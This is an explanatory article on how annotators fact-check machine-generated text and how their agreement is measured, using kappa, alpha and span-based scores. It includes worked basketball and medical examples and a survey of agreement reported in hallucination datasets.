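# Agreement between annotators in manual fact-checking of generated text, and how many annotators each text needs

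## What does fact-checking a generated text involve?

Fact-checking a generated text means comparing the statements a computer program wrote with evidence and recording which are wrong. The text may be a chatbot's answer to a medical question, a summary of a news article, or a match report based on a table of scores. Researchers and companies do this to learn how often a system makes mistakes, which many of them call hallucinations, and to produce an answer key for testing automatic error detectors. These detectors include LLM judges, which are language models prompted to find or label errors in a text.

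Researchers call the people who do the checking annotators. Two annotators who check the same text often return different lists of errors. Whether annotators agree is a separate question from whether they find the errors in the text, though people easily confuse the two. Two annotators can agree completely because both overlooked the same mistake, or disagree because only one read carefully.

### Three ways to set the task

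The most detailed task is to mark error spans. An annotator reads the whole text and highlights each stretch of words that is wrong, often adding the type of error and a correction. Huang and Lane (2026), in *SHAM-Bench*, pooled 6,461 texts with such marks from six datasets. They point out that a single verdict on a whole response is useful for screening but does not show where the errors are, whereas marked spans let an editor keep the correct parts and repair the rest. The drawback is that spans have imprecise boundaries. According to *Enoki* (2026), annotators frequently highlight a longer phrase that contains the error instead of only the wrong words, so two people who caught the same mistake can mark spans of different lengths.

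Other projects first split the text into units and ask for one label per unit. A unit may be a sentence, a paragraph, or a claim, which is a single proposition that can be checked on its own. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, used a language model to split 170 machine-written answers into 1,913 claims, about eleven per answer. Three annotators then labelled each claim as Supported, Refuted or NotEnoughInfo, using web pages collected beforehand. For example, the claim that calling an ambulance in Japan normally costs money is Refuted, because one of the collected pages states that the service is free. With fixed units, annotators don't have to decide where an error begins and ends, and agreement is easy to compute because everyone labels the same items. However, annotators can miss an error that arises only when two sentences are next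 to each other.

The third task is to rate the whole text on a scale. In *CQA-Eval* (2025), by Bologna, Pan and colleagues, physicians read answers to patients' questions and rated whether each answer was correct on a five-point scale from "Disagree" to "Agree". This took them about half as long as judging up to six of the answer's sentences one by one. But a long answer can contain both correct and incorrect statements, and a single score doesn't distinguish between them. More carefully worded scales have a related problem. The scale in *Topic-aware Large Language Models for Summarizing the Lived Healthcare Experiences* (2025) runs from "Wholly inaccurate" to no inaccuracies, with "Largely inaccurate", one substantive inaccuracy and one minor inaccuracy in between. A summary with three minor inaccuracies has no obvious rating on this scale.

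Reiter (2023), in *Evaluating factual accuracy in complex data-to-text*, prefers error marking because ratings from crowdworkers don't show the type or severity of the errors. Ratings remain common, though. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, reviewed 284 papers in which people judged long generated texts on accuracy or any other quality. About 22% of the papers used an agree–disagree scale, 21% used a numeric one, and 26% collected yes-or-no judgements. Some projects combine tasks. In *Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026), annotators first rated a chatbot's medical answer as a whole on three points and then went through it section by section.

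### True in the world, or faithful to the source?

Whichever task they choose, the organisers have to decide what counts as an error. *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems* (Thomson and Reiter, 2020) examines basketball reports that programs wrote from tables of game statistics. One report announced that the Phoenix Suns would play their next game away against the Boston Celtics. The program had no data about the next game, so it made this up. If the guess happened to be right, an annotator checking faithfulness to the source would still mark an error, because nothing in the data supports the sentence, but an annotator checking truth in the world would not.

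Thomson and Reiter chose to check for truth, mainly because they think readers care about it. They also had practical reasons, since annotators who know basketball can use the websites they already trust, and nobody has to work out what data each program had. A faithfulness check would also penalise sensible inferences. If the data record a home game for the Memphis Grizzlies but not the arena, a report that places the game in Memphis goes beyond the data but is nearly always right.

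*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri et al., 2026) defines the two criteria for short questions with a reference answer. An answer fails on faithfulness if it makes any claim that the reference does not support. It fails on factual correctness only if it makes a claim that contradicts the reference or a specific claim that is false. Under both criteria, a bare correct answer passes, while a wrong answer or a correct answer with a false detail added fails. The criteria differ on a correct answer with a true detail that the reference lacks, which fails only on faithfulness.

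Whether an LLM judge is asked to check faithfulness or factual correctness can greatly affect how well it agrees with a person. Valjakka and colleagues gave an LLM judge 300 answers that a person had labelled for factual correctness. With a faithfulness-style prompt, the judge flagged 70 answers that the person had passed and missed 3 that the person had failed. With a prompt for factual correctness, it wrongly flagged 15 and missed 21, which halved its total mistakes but let more errors through. The first result alone could make the judge look worse at fact-checking than it was, because much of the disagreement came from applying a different standard from the person's.

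Faithfulness is still often the right target when the job is to summarise a document, but it isn't always clear whether a sentence is faithful. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an article in which a golfer collects his sixth green jacket, and a summary that credits him with six wins at the Masters tournament. A golf fan would find this fully supported, because the jacket is the winner's prize, but another reader might object that the article never mentions six wins. Ding and colleagues gave such sentences a separate label, which applied to roughly 9% of the sentences that the models wrote. When annotators check whether a claim is true in the world, the verdict can depend on the date. Niwa and colleagues judged every claim as of a stated time, because the answers to 46% of their questions could change.

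### One passage, five errors

Thomson and Reiter illustrate their method with a short report of a Grizzlies win over the Suns, which they assembled from the output of several programs and adjusted by hand. It contains twelve errors, five of which are enough to show the categories.

| Words in the report | Category | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| the "2" in the Grizzlies' record of 5-2 | Number | It should be 0. |
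| "Monday" | Name | The game took place on a Wednesday; days of the week count as names. |
| "leading", said of Marc Gasol and his 18 points | Word | Mike Conley led the Grizzlies, with 24 points. |
| "Isaiah Thomas added" (15 points) | Context | Thomas did score 15, but for the Suns. |
| "averaging 19 points on the season so far" | Not checkable | Data sources give figures per game and per season, not up to a given date. |

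The context error is literally true, but it follows a sentence about the Grizzlies' scoring, so most readers will take Thomas for a Grizzlies player. Reiter argues in *Defining hallucination is not straightforward* that any statement that leads the reader to a false belief should count as an error, true or not. Statements that annotators cannot check are harder to classify, since some of them may be right. Thomson and Reiter included them in their list of errors because most seemed to be wrong in practice, since they tended to need data from earlier games, which the programs did not have. *Real-World Summarization* (Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood, 2025) checked short hotel advertisements against the hotels' descriptions. It used "non-checkable" for a failure of faithfulness, where the advertisement included information missing from the description.

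Now imagine three annotators, A, B and C, who check these sentences, and suppose that the five errors above are the only ones.

| Marked words | A | B | C | Real error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "2" | marked | marked | – | yes |
| "Monday" | marked | marked | marked | yes |
| "leading" | marked | – | marked | yes |
| "Isaiah Thomas added" | – | marked | marked | yes |
| "averaging 19 points…" | – | – | marked | yes |
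| "15" | marked | – | – | no |

The five real errors form the reference list, the final list that researchers use to score annotators or automatic tools. Recall is the share of the reference list that an annotator found. Precision is the share of an annotator's marks that are real errors. Annotator A made four marks, three on real errors and one on a correct number, so A's recall is 60% (three of five) and A's precision is 75% (three of four). B also has a recall of 60%, but a precision of 100%. C found four of the five errors and marked nothing else, so C's recall is 80% and C's precision is 100%.

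These counts require a rule for when a mark matches an error. Reiter and Thomson (2020), in *Shared Task on Evaluating Accuracy*, accept any overlap. In their example, the reference list has three errors, "Miami Heat", "Thursday" and "game-high", and a checker marks "the Miami Heat", "Thursday", "a game-high" and a player's name that was correct. Under their rule, ignoring error categories, the checker has a recall of 100% and a precision of 75%. If the rule required identical wording, the added "the" and "a" would leave "Thursday" as the only match, and recall would fall to 33% and precision to 25%.

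There are several ways to combine the marks of A, B and C into one list. Majority vote keeps only the errors that more than half of the annotators marked. Here it keeps four real errors but drops the season average, which only C marked. Majority vote was the most common method, at 38%, among the papers in the survey by Mei and colleagues that described how they settled disagreements. The union keeps everything that at least one annotator marked. Here that gives six entries, the five real errors and A's mistaken mark on the 15. Adjudication adds a second stage, in which someone reviews the disputed marks and decides which to keep. A good adjudicator would keep the season average and remove the 15, which would make the list correct. But an adjudicator who looks only at disputed marks cannot add an error that all three annotators missed.

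Researchers usually don't have the true list of errors that the example assumes, so they have to build a reference list from annotators' marks. Thomson and Reiter built theirs by majority vote among three people. In the example, the same procedure would give a reference list of four errors, without the season average. C was right to mark the season average, but that mark would now count as a false alarm, just like A's mark on the 15. C's recall and precision would both drop to 75%, the same as A's, and B would score best despite finding fewer errors than C.

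### Why annotators disagree

The usual measures of agreement, kappa and alpha, show how much annotators differ but not why. At least three reasons matter, and they need different remedies.

The simplest reason annotators disagree is that someone overlooked an error. A and B read past the season average rather than considering it and deciding to accept it. Thomson and Reiter looked at the cases where only two of three annotators marked an error, and judged that most were oversights by the third. Adding annotators helps with oversights because one may catch what another missed.

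Annotators can also read the same word differently. In the pilot rounds of the basketball study, they disagreed about a sentence that credited the Milwaukee Bucks' "frontcourt" with most of the damage. Some took the frontcourt to be three players and others only two, and the sentence was true on one reading and false on the other. Adding a fourth annotator cannot settle that kind of disagreement. Thomson and Reiter tried a glossary but dropped it, partly because people don't look up words they think they know. Vaguer words, such as "led", are harder still. Thomson and Reiter (2021), in *Generation Challenges*, describe occasional disputes over whether a player led the team. A player with 25 points and nothing else led the scoring, but a teammate with 22 points, 10 assists and 10 rebounds arguably led the team. Grammar can also make a sentence ambiguous. Ding and colleagues cite a summary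 in which a factory moved because of "pollution concerns and protests in 2007". The source supports the sentence if 2007 is the year of the protests, but not if it is the year of the move. They record both readings and label the sentence Ambiguous, so that neither annotator counts as wrong.

Finally, one mistake may have two valid corrections. Suppose a report credits Lou Williams with 30 points and 6 rebounds, but Williams had 14 and 1, and the reported figures are Solomon Hill's. An annotator can correct the name and count one error, or correct both numbers and count two. Thomson and Reiter told annotators to choose the correction that needs the fewest changes, which here means correcting the name. But the shortest correction is not always easy to find. In one confusing sentence about a nonexistent "Dwyane Dragic", two annotators took the name to mean Goran Dragic and marked seven errors,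 while the third took it to mean Lou Williams and marked nine. In other sentences the two corrections are equally short, so annotators can't use the rule to choose between them.

In such a case, the annotators all see that the sentence is false but mark different words in it, which causes problems when their marks are combined. If one annotator marks Williams's name and another marks the two numbers, the union contains three errors, although one correction would fix the sentence. If a third annotator overlooks the sentence, majority vote discards all the marks, although two of the three annotators knew the sentence was wrong.

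## How is agreement between annotators calculated, and what can it hide?

Researchers usually report agreement between annotators as a single number. The standard measures apply to fixed items, such as sentences or claims, and error spans need different measures.

### Correcting for chance

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items to which two annotators gave the same label:

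$$A_o = \frac{\text{items with the same label}}{\text{all items}}$$

Two annotators who gave the same label to 90 of 100 claims have a percentage agreement of 90%, but some of that agreement may be due to chance. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) describes a task with two labels, one of which fits 95% of the items. Two people who assigned labels at random in those proportions would both pick the common label for 90.25% of the items and the rare one for 0.25%. They would agree on 90.5% of the items, slightly more than the two annotators above. Chance agreement also depends on the number of labels. People choosing at random between two equally likely labels agree half the time, but with three they agree a third of the time.

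Chance-corrected measures subtract this luck:

$$\frac{A_o - A_e}{1 - A_e}$$

Here $A_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The top of the fraction is how much agreement the annotators reached beyond chance, and the bottom is the most they could have reached beyond chance. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at the level expected by chance, and a negative score means agreement below that level. The measures differ mainly in how they estimate $A_e$.

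Cohen's kappa is for two annotators who have both labelled every item. It assumes that each annotator, if labelling at random, would still use each label as often as they really did. If $p_1(k)$ and $p_2(k)$ are the shares of items to which the two annotators gave label $k$, then

$$A_e = \sum_k p_1(k)\,p_2(k)$$

Suppose one annotator labels 30% of the items as errors, the other labels 40%, and they agree on 70% of the items. Chance agreement is 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.54, and kappa is (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.35.

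Fleiss' kappa is for larger groups. For each item, it takes the share of annotator pairs who agree, and $A_o$ is the average of those shares. If three annotators split two to one, one pair out of three agrees, so the item scores 1/3. For chance agreement, Fleiss' kappa pools everyone's labels and assumes that all annotators draw from the same pool:

$$A_e = \sum_k p(k)^2$$

where $p(k)$ is the share of all the labels that are $k$. Every item needs the same number of labels, though not necessarily from the same people.

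Krippendorff's alpha uses disagreement instead:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the disagreement between annotators on the same item, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if the same labels were reassigned to the items at random. Like Fleiss' kappa, alpha pools the labels, and the two are almost equal for unordered categories. But researchers can also calculate alpha when some items have more labels than others, and they can weight some disagreements more heavily, so that on a five-point scale a gap between 1 and 5 counts for more than a gap between 4 and 5. Different weights produce different alphas from the same labels.

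| Measure | Annotators | Missing labels | What chance means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | two, or an average over pairs | skips items that only one person labelled | no correction |
| Cohen's kappa | two | not allowed | each annotator keeps their own label frequencies |
| Fleiss' kappa | three or more | every item needs equally many labels | all annotators share one set of frequencies |
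| Krippendorff's alpha | two or more | allowed | all annotators share one set of frequencies |

Alpha for two annotators is not quite the same as Cohen's kappa, because only alpha pools the labels. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to choosing among these measures, equates the two. When one annotator is stricter than the other, Cohen's kappa treats part of that difference as expected, so it comes out higher. Artstein and Poesio recommend a pooled measure for the common case where several people label a small sample to show how far one can trust the rest of the data, in which each item has only one annotator. The label on each of those remaining items depends on whether the strict or the lenient annotator got it, so the measure should count the difference in strictness in full. The effect on the score is usually small. In the example above, pooling the labels lowers it from 0.35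 to 0.34.

### A worked example: 85% agreement and an alpha of 0.15

Cecil and Freedman had annotators label whether sections of chatbots' medical answers contained an error. The number of annotators varied, so they used alpha. They also counted every pair of labels that two annotators gave to the same section.

| Pair of labels | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both "error" | 313 | 2.4% |
| Both "no error" | 10,859 | 82.2% |
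| One of each | 2,045 | 15.5% |
| All pairs | 13,217 | 100% |

The annotators agreed in 313 + 10,859 = 11,172 pairs, so percentage agreement is 11,172 / 13,217, or about 85%.

For chance agreement, the first step is the prevalence of errors, the share of labels that say "error". The 13,217 pairs contain 26,434 labels, of which 2 × 313 + 2,045 = 2,671 say "error". That is a prevalence of 10.1%. Two people labelling at random at that rate would both say "error" in 0.101² = 1.0% of pairs and both say "no error" in 0.899² = 80.8%, so they would agree in about 82%. The corrected score is

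$$\frac{0.845 - 0.818}{1 - 0.818} \approx 0.15$$

This matches the alpha of 0.15 that Cecil and Freedman report. The two values need not be identical, because sections with many annotators supply more pairs and so count for more here than in alpha. Weighting every section equally changes the result only slightly, to 0.14.

Nearly all of the 85% agreement comes from pairs in which neither annotator saw an error. At least one annotator saw an error in 2,358 pairs, and both did in only 313 of those (13%).

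When one annotator in these pairs said "error", the other also did 23% of the time (626 of 2,671 labels). When one said "no error", the other said "error" 9% of the time. By Artstein and Poesio's algebra, the corrected score with two labels and pooled frequencies is exactly the difference between these rates, 0.234 − 0.086 = 0.148. If errors are rare, the second rate is usually small, so the score depends mostly on how often annotators agree on errors.

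This is called the prevalence problem. When one label is much more common than the other, annotators can agree on most items and still get a low kappa or alpha. If half of the labels in the medical data had been "error", with the same 85% agreement split evenly between the two labels, the corrected score would have been 0.69. Both annotators would then have seen an error in 73% of the pairs where at least one did, instead of 13%.

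Some researchers call this a paradox and look for measures that avoid it. One older measure, Bennett's S, assumes that all labels are equally likely by chance, which gives 0.69 on the medical pairs. Gwet's AC1, which James lists for unbalanced data, estimates chance agreement on the same pairs at only 18% and gives about 0.81. Artstein and Poesio defend the low score. They argue that someone who labelled everything "no error" would agree with most colleagues most of the time, so a measure should test whether annotators can agree on the rare label. This seems right for fact-checking, since annotators are there to find errors.

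But a corrected score is hard to compare across datasets with different prevalence. Artstein and Poesio give two invented examples in which two people mark where new segments begin in a text of 50 utterances. When the segments are long, the annotators disagree about 2 utterances and score 0.65. When the segments are short, they disagree about 6 but score 0.75, because boundaries are more common.

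So researchers should report agreement on the errors themselves beside the overall figure, and say which measure of it they used. Preferably, they should also report the three counts, from which readers can calculate any of these measures. In the medical data, 13% of the pairs with at least one "error" label had two, while a second annotator confirmed the first one's "error" label 23% of the time. With random labelling, that 23% would be about 10%.

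Separate figures for each type of error are useful too. *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?* (2026) compares annotators' first and second passes over the same 90 descriptions of video clips. In the Italian data, kappa ranged from 0.19 for missing names to 0.66 for wording influenced by English. Kappa can also hide a change in strictness. In the German data, kappa for wrongly described actions was 0.45, but the annotator marked far fewer of these errors in the second pass. Of the second-pass marks, 75% matched a mark from the first pass, but only 43% of the first-pass marks reappeared.

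Rare errors also require a large sample. Artstein and Poesio report a rule from Klaus Krippendorff, the creator of alpha, that each label should be frequent enough to produce at least five agreements by chance. If 10% of labels are "error", two annotators both choose "error" by chance on about 1% of items, so the sample needs around 500 items. If only 5% of labels are "error", it needs around 2,000.

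### Measuring agreement on error spans

Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLMs as Span Annotators* that Cohen's kappa doesn't apply to spans, because it needs a fixed list of items and annotators mark different numbers of spans in different places. In particular, there is no natural way to count the spans that both annotators correctly left unmarked.

Annotators A and B checked the basketball report about the Grizzlies. Both marked the same two errors, A marked two more, and B marked one more. For these same marks, percentage agreement and kappa depend on a guess about how many separate facts in the report could have been wrong. If the guess is 10, percentage agreement is 70% and kappa is 0.35. With 100 facts, the figures are 97% and 0.56, and with 1,000 they are 99.7% and 0.57.

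As that number grows, kappa approaches a limit that depends only on the marks:

$$\frac{2d}{2d + b + c}$$

where $d$ is the number of shared marks, and $b$ and $c$ are the numbers that only one annotator made. For A and B, this is 4/7, or 0.57. *Kappa statistic to measure agreement beyond chance in free-response assessments* proposes this limit as a measure in its own right for cases where the non-findings are too numerous to count. It is the share of all marks that the other annotator confirmed.

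The same formula gives the F1 score, a common way to compare two sets of spans. Researchers treat one annotator's marks as the reference, calculate the other's precision and recall, and combine these into F1. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2024) objects that such scores compare only two people at a time and don't correct for chance agreement. It also notes that switching which annotator is the reference swaps precision and recall, although F1 stays the same. The objection about chance is weaker for short errors in long texts, where two people are unlikely to mark the same few words by chance.

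Deciding when two marks match is a harder problem. In *SwissGov-RSD* (2025), annotators marked differences in meaning between related documents. For the English–German documents, one annotator marked 89 differences and the other 63. Under a loose matching rule, 31 pairs of marks matched, and under two progressively stricter rules, 21 and 17 did. The formula above gives agreement of 41%, 28% and 22% for the three rules.

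Kasner and colleagues avoid a cutoff by giving partial credit for each shared character. If one annotator marks "a game-high" and the other marks "game-high", they share 9 of the first annotator's 11 characters and all 9 of the second's, so F1 is 0.90. This works well for small differences in boundaries, but it gives a low score when two annotators catch the same mistake and only one of them marks the whole sentence. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports F1 both by shared characters and by any overlap, so readers can separate disagreement about boundaries from disagreement about errors.

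Researchers can also treat every word, or token, as an item. Each token gets a label for its error type, or 0 if it is outside any span, and alpha is calculated on the tokens. This solves the problem of counting non-errors, but long spans then affect alpha more than short ones. In the Grizzlies report, overlooking the eight words of "averaging 19 points on the season so far" would lower an annotator's agreement much more than overlooking the wrong "2" in the team's record, though each is one error.

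Results can still be useful when annotators agree little on tokens. In *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (2026), alpha among three annotators was 0.37 for tokens but 0.90 for the total number of errors each annotator found in each system's texts. The annotators largely agreed about which systems made more errors, even though they often marked different words. That agreement is enough to rank the systems, but not to build a reference list of errors, because two annotators can reach similar totals by finding different errors.

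Overlap scores and token labels can both be misleading when one annotator treats a mistake as one error and another treats it as two. In the sentence that gave Solomon Hill's figures to Lou Williams, an annotator who marks the name and one who marks the two numbers have an overlap of zero, although both caught the mistake. Researchers can instead match the annotators' marks error by error, using their explanations or corrections as well as the position of the words. *ArabiGEE* (2026), a study of grammar errors in Arabic, used a similar method. Two annotators listed the errors in each of 1,000 pairs of original and corrected words, and an algorithm matched the errors in their lists to maximize agreement. The lists were identical for 78.7% of the word pairs, and about a quarter of the other 213 differed in the number of errors. For factual errors, this kind of matching probably comes closest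 to measuring what researchers want to know, but someone may have to judge whether two explanations describe the same mistake.

If both annotators leave a text unmarked, they agree completely, but this doesn't affect F1 because there are no marks to count. Gamma, a chance-corrected measure based on the best alignment between two sets of spans, is undefined if either set is empty. Kasner and colleagues therefore add a score for texts that at least one annotator left unmarked, which is 1 divided by one plus the number of marks the other annotator made. The score is 1 if neither marked anything, 1/2 if the other made one mark, and 1/3 if the other made two.

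### How high should the score be?

Many papers describe kappa values in words, using a scale from *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977). On this scale, values up to 0.20 are "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial", and higher values "almost perfect".

Landis and Koch called these divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing one example. In that example, two neurologists sorted patients into four classes, from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or none. They chose the same class for 43% of the patients from Winnipeg and 48% of those from New Orleans. Kappa is about 0.21 and 0.30, both of which count as "fair", even though the neurologists disagreed about more than half of the patients in each group.

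Researchers who study language more often use a stricter rule from Krippendorff, under which values above 0.8 are reliable and values between 0.67 and 0.8 allow only tentative conclusions. According to Artstein and Poesio, Krippendorff first proposed the 0.67 limit very cautiously, and by 2004 considered even 0.8 "a pretty low standard". A kappa of 0.78 is "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale and excellent on another that Klie and colleagues cite, but allows only tentative conclusions under Krippendorff's rule.

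These limits have no theoretical basis and don't take prevalence into account. A cutoff of 0.67 would reject the annotators who disagreed about 2 utterances out of 50 but accept, at least tentatively, those who disagreed about 6. Klie and colleagues advise researchers to justify their limit and compare their score with scores from similar tasks. The required level also depends on the purpose, as the alphas of 0.37 and 0.90 from the same marks show. A very low score is still a warning. An alpha of 0.15 falls short on every scale, and the counts in the medical data show that annotators seldom flagged the same sections.

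### Annotators can agree and be wrong

Even perfect agreement doesn't show that annotators found the errors. For example, suppose four sentences in a ten-sentence text are false. If Ada and Ben both mark only the first false sentence, they agree perfectly but miss three errors. If Cem marks the first three false sentences and Dora marks the last three, they find all four errors between them, even though they disagree on two sentences.

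| | Ada and Ben | Cem and Dora |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | 100% | 80% |
| Cohen's kappa | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| Recall of each annotator | 25% | 75% |
| Errors found by at least one of the two | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

Ada and Ben score better on any measure of agreement, yet each of them missed three of the four errors. Correcting for chance doesn't reveal these misses, because they agree perfectly on both the rare label and the common one.

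Annotators might overlook the same errors because some false statements are plausible or hard to look up, or because annotators with similar training share a misconception. James notes that tight deadlines lead to superficial judgements and may inflate agreement. In fact-checking, two people who skim a text will probably agree that most of it is fine. Agreement also rises if annotators discuss items before labelling them, so Krippendorff requires them to work independently from written instructions. This prevents one annotator from adopting another's view, but they can still overlook the same errors.

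Kasner and colleagues paid crowdworkers who had passed a qualification test to mark errors in short reports that language models wrote from data. They then reviewed 108 of the marks and judged only 49 (45%) to be correct. Another 17 had the wrong error category. The best LLM judges of early 2025 agreed with the crowdworkers about as well as the crowdworkers agreed with each other, but this is weak evidence that the judges were accurate, because so many of the crowdworkers' marks were wrong. Low agreement was also misleading. The LLM marks that Kasner and colleagues judged correct had just 24% of their characters in common with human marks of the same category, or 51% if the category was ignored. A researcher who treated the human marks as the reference list would have counted many of those correct marks as false alarms.

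## How many people check each text in published studies, and how well do they agree?

Published studies usually have two or three annotators, and only about half of them report how well the annotators agreed.

*Do My Eyes Deceive Me?* (Schmidtová, Calò et al., 2025) surveyed 64 human evaluations of hallucination from papers published between 2019 and 2024. Eleven don't state the number of annotators, and 27 give no agreement score. Of those 27, one had a single annotator per text and seven don't state how many they had, so these eight may have had no agreement to measure. The other 19 could have calculated agreement but didn't report it. Agreement was classed as high in 20 of the 37 evaluations that reported it, medium in 15 and low in only 2. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that researchers tend to leave out low scores, partly because reviewers may judge a paper more harshly for them.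 If so, published scores overstate how consistent annotators are.

Mei and colleagues found even less reporting in their 284 papers on long generated texts, of which only 46% reported agreement. The number of annotators was given in 77% of the papers, and the median was three. Three was also the most common number (32% of the papers that gave a number), followed by two (20%). Klie and colleagues examined 591 papers that introduced text datasets of any kind. About 300 of them used human annotators, and 52% of those reported agreement.

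Small differences between these percentages mean little, because each survey relied mainly on one reader per paper. When Mei and colleagues tested their readers on five papers, the readers agreed with the lead authors on 81% of the yes-or-no questions, with a kappa of 0.51.

Many papers also leave out how they combined several labels into one. Klie and colleagues found no clear account of this for 46% of the datasets that consist of labels. Another 34% used a majority vote, and in 14% someone chose the final labels by hand. Only about 30% of the papers that Mei and colleagues reviewed describe any way of resolving disagreements.

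The number of annotators in a study can be much higher than the number who read each text. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024), a study of generated biographies, hired three freelancers with fact-checking experience to check 300 paragraphs. Two people checked 10% of the paragraphs, and one person checked each of the rest. Mei and colleagues would still count this as three annotators. Dataset projects also commonly collect more than one label for only part of their data. Of 288 agreement scores that Klie and colleagues examined, 91 came from only part of the data, because the researchers had saved money by collecting a single label for most items. Half of those 91 scores were based on about 200 items or fewer, whereas Klie and colleagues recommend at least 500.

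The share of papers on long generated texts that include human evaluation also fell from 61% in 2023 to 43% in 2025, by Mei and colleagues' counts. They used three language models to screen thousands of conference papers and identified 1,891 that studied long generated texts and included human evaluation.

### Agreement in individual datasets

The agreement scores of individual datasets come from very different tasks. For *RAGTruth* (2024), two people independently compared each response with the documents or data the model had received and labelled it. A third reviewed the response if their labels differed considerably. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) presents TRIVIA+, a dataset of document-based answers with three votes per answer.

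*FActScore* (2023) introduced a method that splits a text into single claims, called atomic facts, and scores the text by the share of them that a chosen source supports. The method assumes that whether the source supports a fact is "undebatable". But when two annotators labelled the atomic facts in generated biographies for *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, they disagreed on 15% to 26% of them, depending on which model had written the text. Some of these disagreements may have been about relevance rather than support, because the annotators could also label a fact "Irrelevant".

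In two other datasets, annotators had help finding the errors. For *HalluVerse25* (2025), they saw an original sentence next to an edited version and labelled the type of error the edit introduced. For *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), experts annotated Arabic answers, and trained research assistants then reviewed the annotated records.

Mu-SHROOM is a 2025 dataset of answers to questions in 14 languages. Its annotators marked error spans and could consult any Wikipedia page. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) calculated agreement for the Chinese part in *Annotating Hallucinations in Question-Answering using Rewriting*. They note that newer benchmarks such as HaluEval and Mu-SHROOM mostly test question answering, where annotators often have no fixed source to check against. By contrast, the three annotators in *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* could check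 weather reports, phone descriptions and other texts against the data the models had used to write them.

| Dataset | Texts | Unit | Annotators per item | Statistic | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *RAGTruth*, 2024 | answers, summaries and reports based on a source | whole response | two graduates from a professional vendor | percentage agreement | 91.8% |
| | | error span | same | percentage agreement | 78.8% |
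| *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, 2024 | biographies | atomic fact | two freelancers for 10% of paragraphs, one for the rest | percentage agreement | 74–85% |
| *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, 2026 | answers based on documents | whole answer | three | Fleiss' kappa | 0.46 |
| *HalluVerse25*, 2025 | edited sentences | type of error in a sentence | two native speakers | Cohen's kappa | 0.72–0.81 |
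| *HalluTruthQA-4K*, 2026 | Arabic answers | whole answer | an expert and a reviewer | Cohen's kappa | 0.92 |
| | | characters in error spans | same | F1 | 0.88 |
| Mu-SHROOM (Chinese), 2025 | answers to questions | token | up to six | percentage agreement | 46% |
| *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data*, 2026 | reports based on data | token | three researchers | alpha | 0.37 |
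| | | number of errors in a text | same | alpha | 0.58 |
| | | average errors per system | same | alpha | 0.90 |

Agreement differs even more between two studies from the earlier sections. Annotators reached a kappa of 0.79 in Thomson and Reiter's basketball study and an alpha of 0.15 in Cecil and Freedman's medical study.

The older agreement scores are for texts written by models that are now outdated. *LUMINA* (2025) lists the six models behind RAGTruth as three sizes of Llama 2, Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. ChatGPT and two small open models from the same period wrote the biographies. Agreement may differ on texts from current models, which make different and often fewer mistakes.

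### Why the scores differ

One reason is the prevalence of errors, which varies greatly between models. In the question-answering part of RAGTruth, 4.4% of GPT-4's answers contain an error, compared with 51.2% of Llama-2-7B's, according to *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026). At GPT-4's rate, chance agreement would be 91.6%, so RAGTruth's 91.8% would correspond to a chance-corrected score of 0.03. At Llama-2-7B's rate, chance agreement would be 50% and the corrected score 0.84. The published figure combines all six models and three tasks, so it doesn't show how well annotators agreed on any one model's errors. For the same reason, the percentages in the table can't be used to rank RAGTruth above or below the datasets that report kappa or alpha.

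The high kappas for HalluVerse25 and HalluTruthQA-4K are not comparable with the others either, because they don't measure how often two people who read a text separately would find the same mistakes. In HalluVerse25, an annotator could see what had changed between the two sentences, so the score mostly reflects agreement about the type of error. In HalluTruthQA-4K, a reviewer who saw the expert's annotation could accept it without searching for further errors.

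Agreement also depends on the size of the unit. In RAGTruth, agreement was 13 percentage points lower for spans than for whole responses. Two annotators can agree that a response contains an error while marking different words, or even different errors. In the cross-domain data-to-text study, averaging over many texts cancelled out some of the differences between annotators, so agreement was highest for whole systems. The systems also differed greatly, with annotators finding an average of 0.22 errors per ice hockey report for the best system and 4.47 for the worst. Annotators would probably agree less on how to rank systems of more similar quality.

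In *LongEval* (2023), annotators agreed better when they judged small parts of a summary than when they rated the whole summary. The researchers averaged the judgements of the parts into a score for the summary and measured how much those scores varied between annotators. Small units gave the annotators simpler questions. Averaging also evened out some of their disagreements, so their scores for a summary can be close even if they disagree about particular parts. The result supports using fixed units rather than overall ratings to score each summary, but it doesn't show that annotators will find the same errors.

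Agreement can depend as much on the type of error as on the unit. In the cross-domain study, alpha for incorrect facts was 0.37 for tokens and 0.81 for systems. For misleading statements, it was 0.02 and −0.07, so the annotators didn't agree on which systems produced more of them. This is partly because misleading statements were rare. GPT-5.1, which the researchers used as an LLM judge, marked 284 incorrect facts in the same 240 texts but only 35 misleading statements. The category was also hard to apply consistently, since a second LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, marked 95 misleading statements in those texts.

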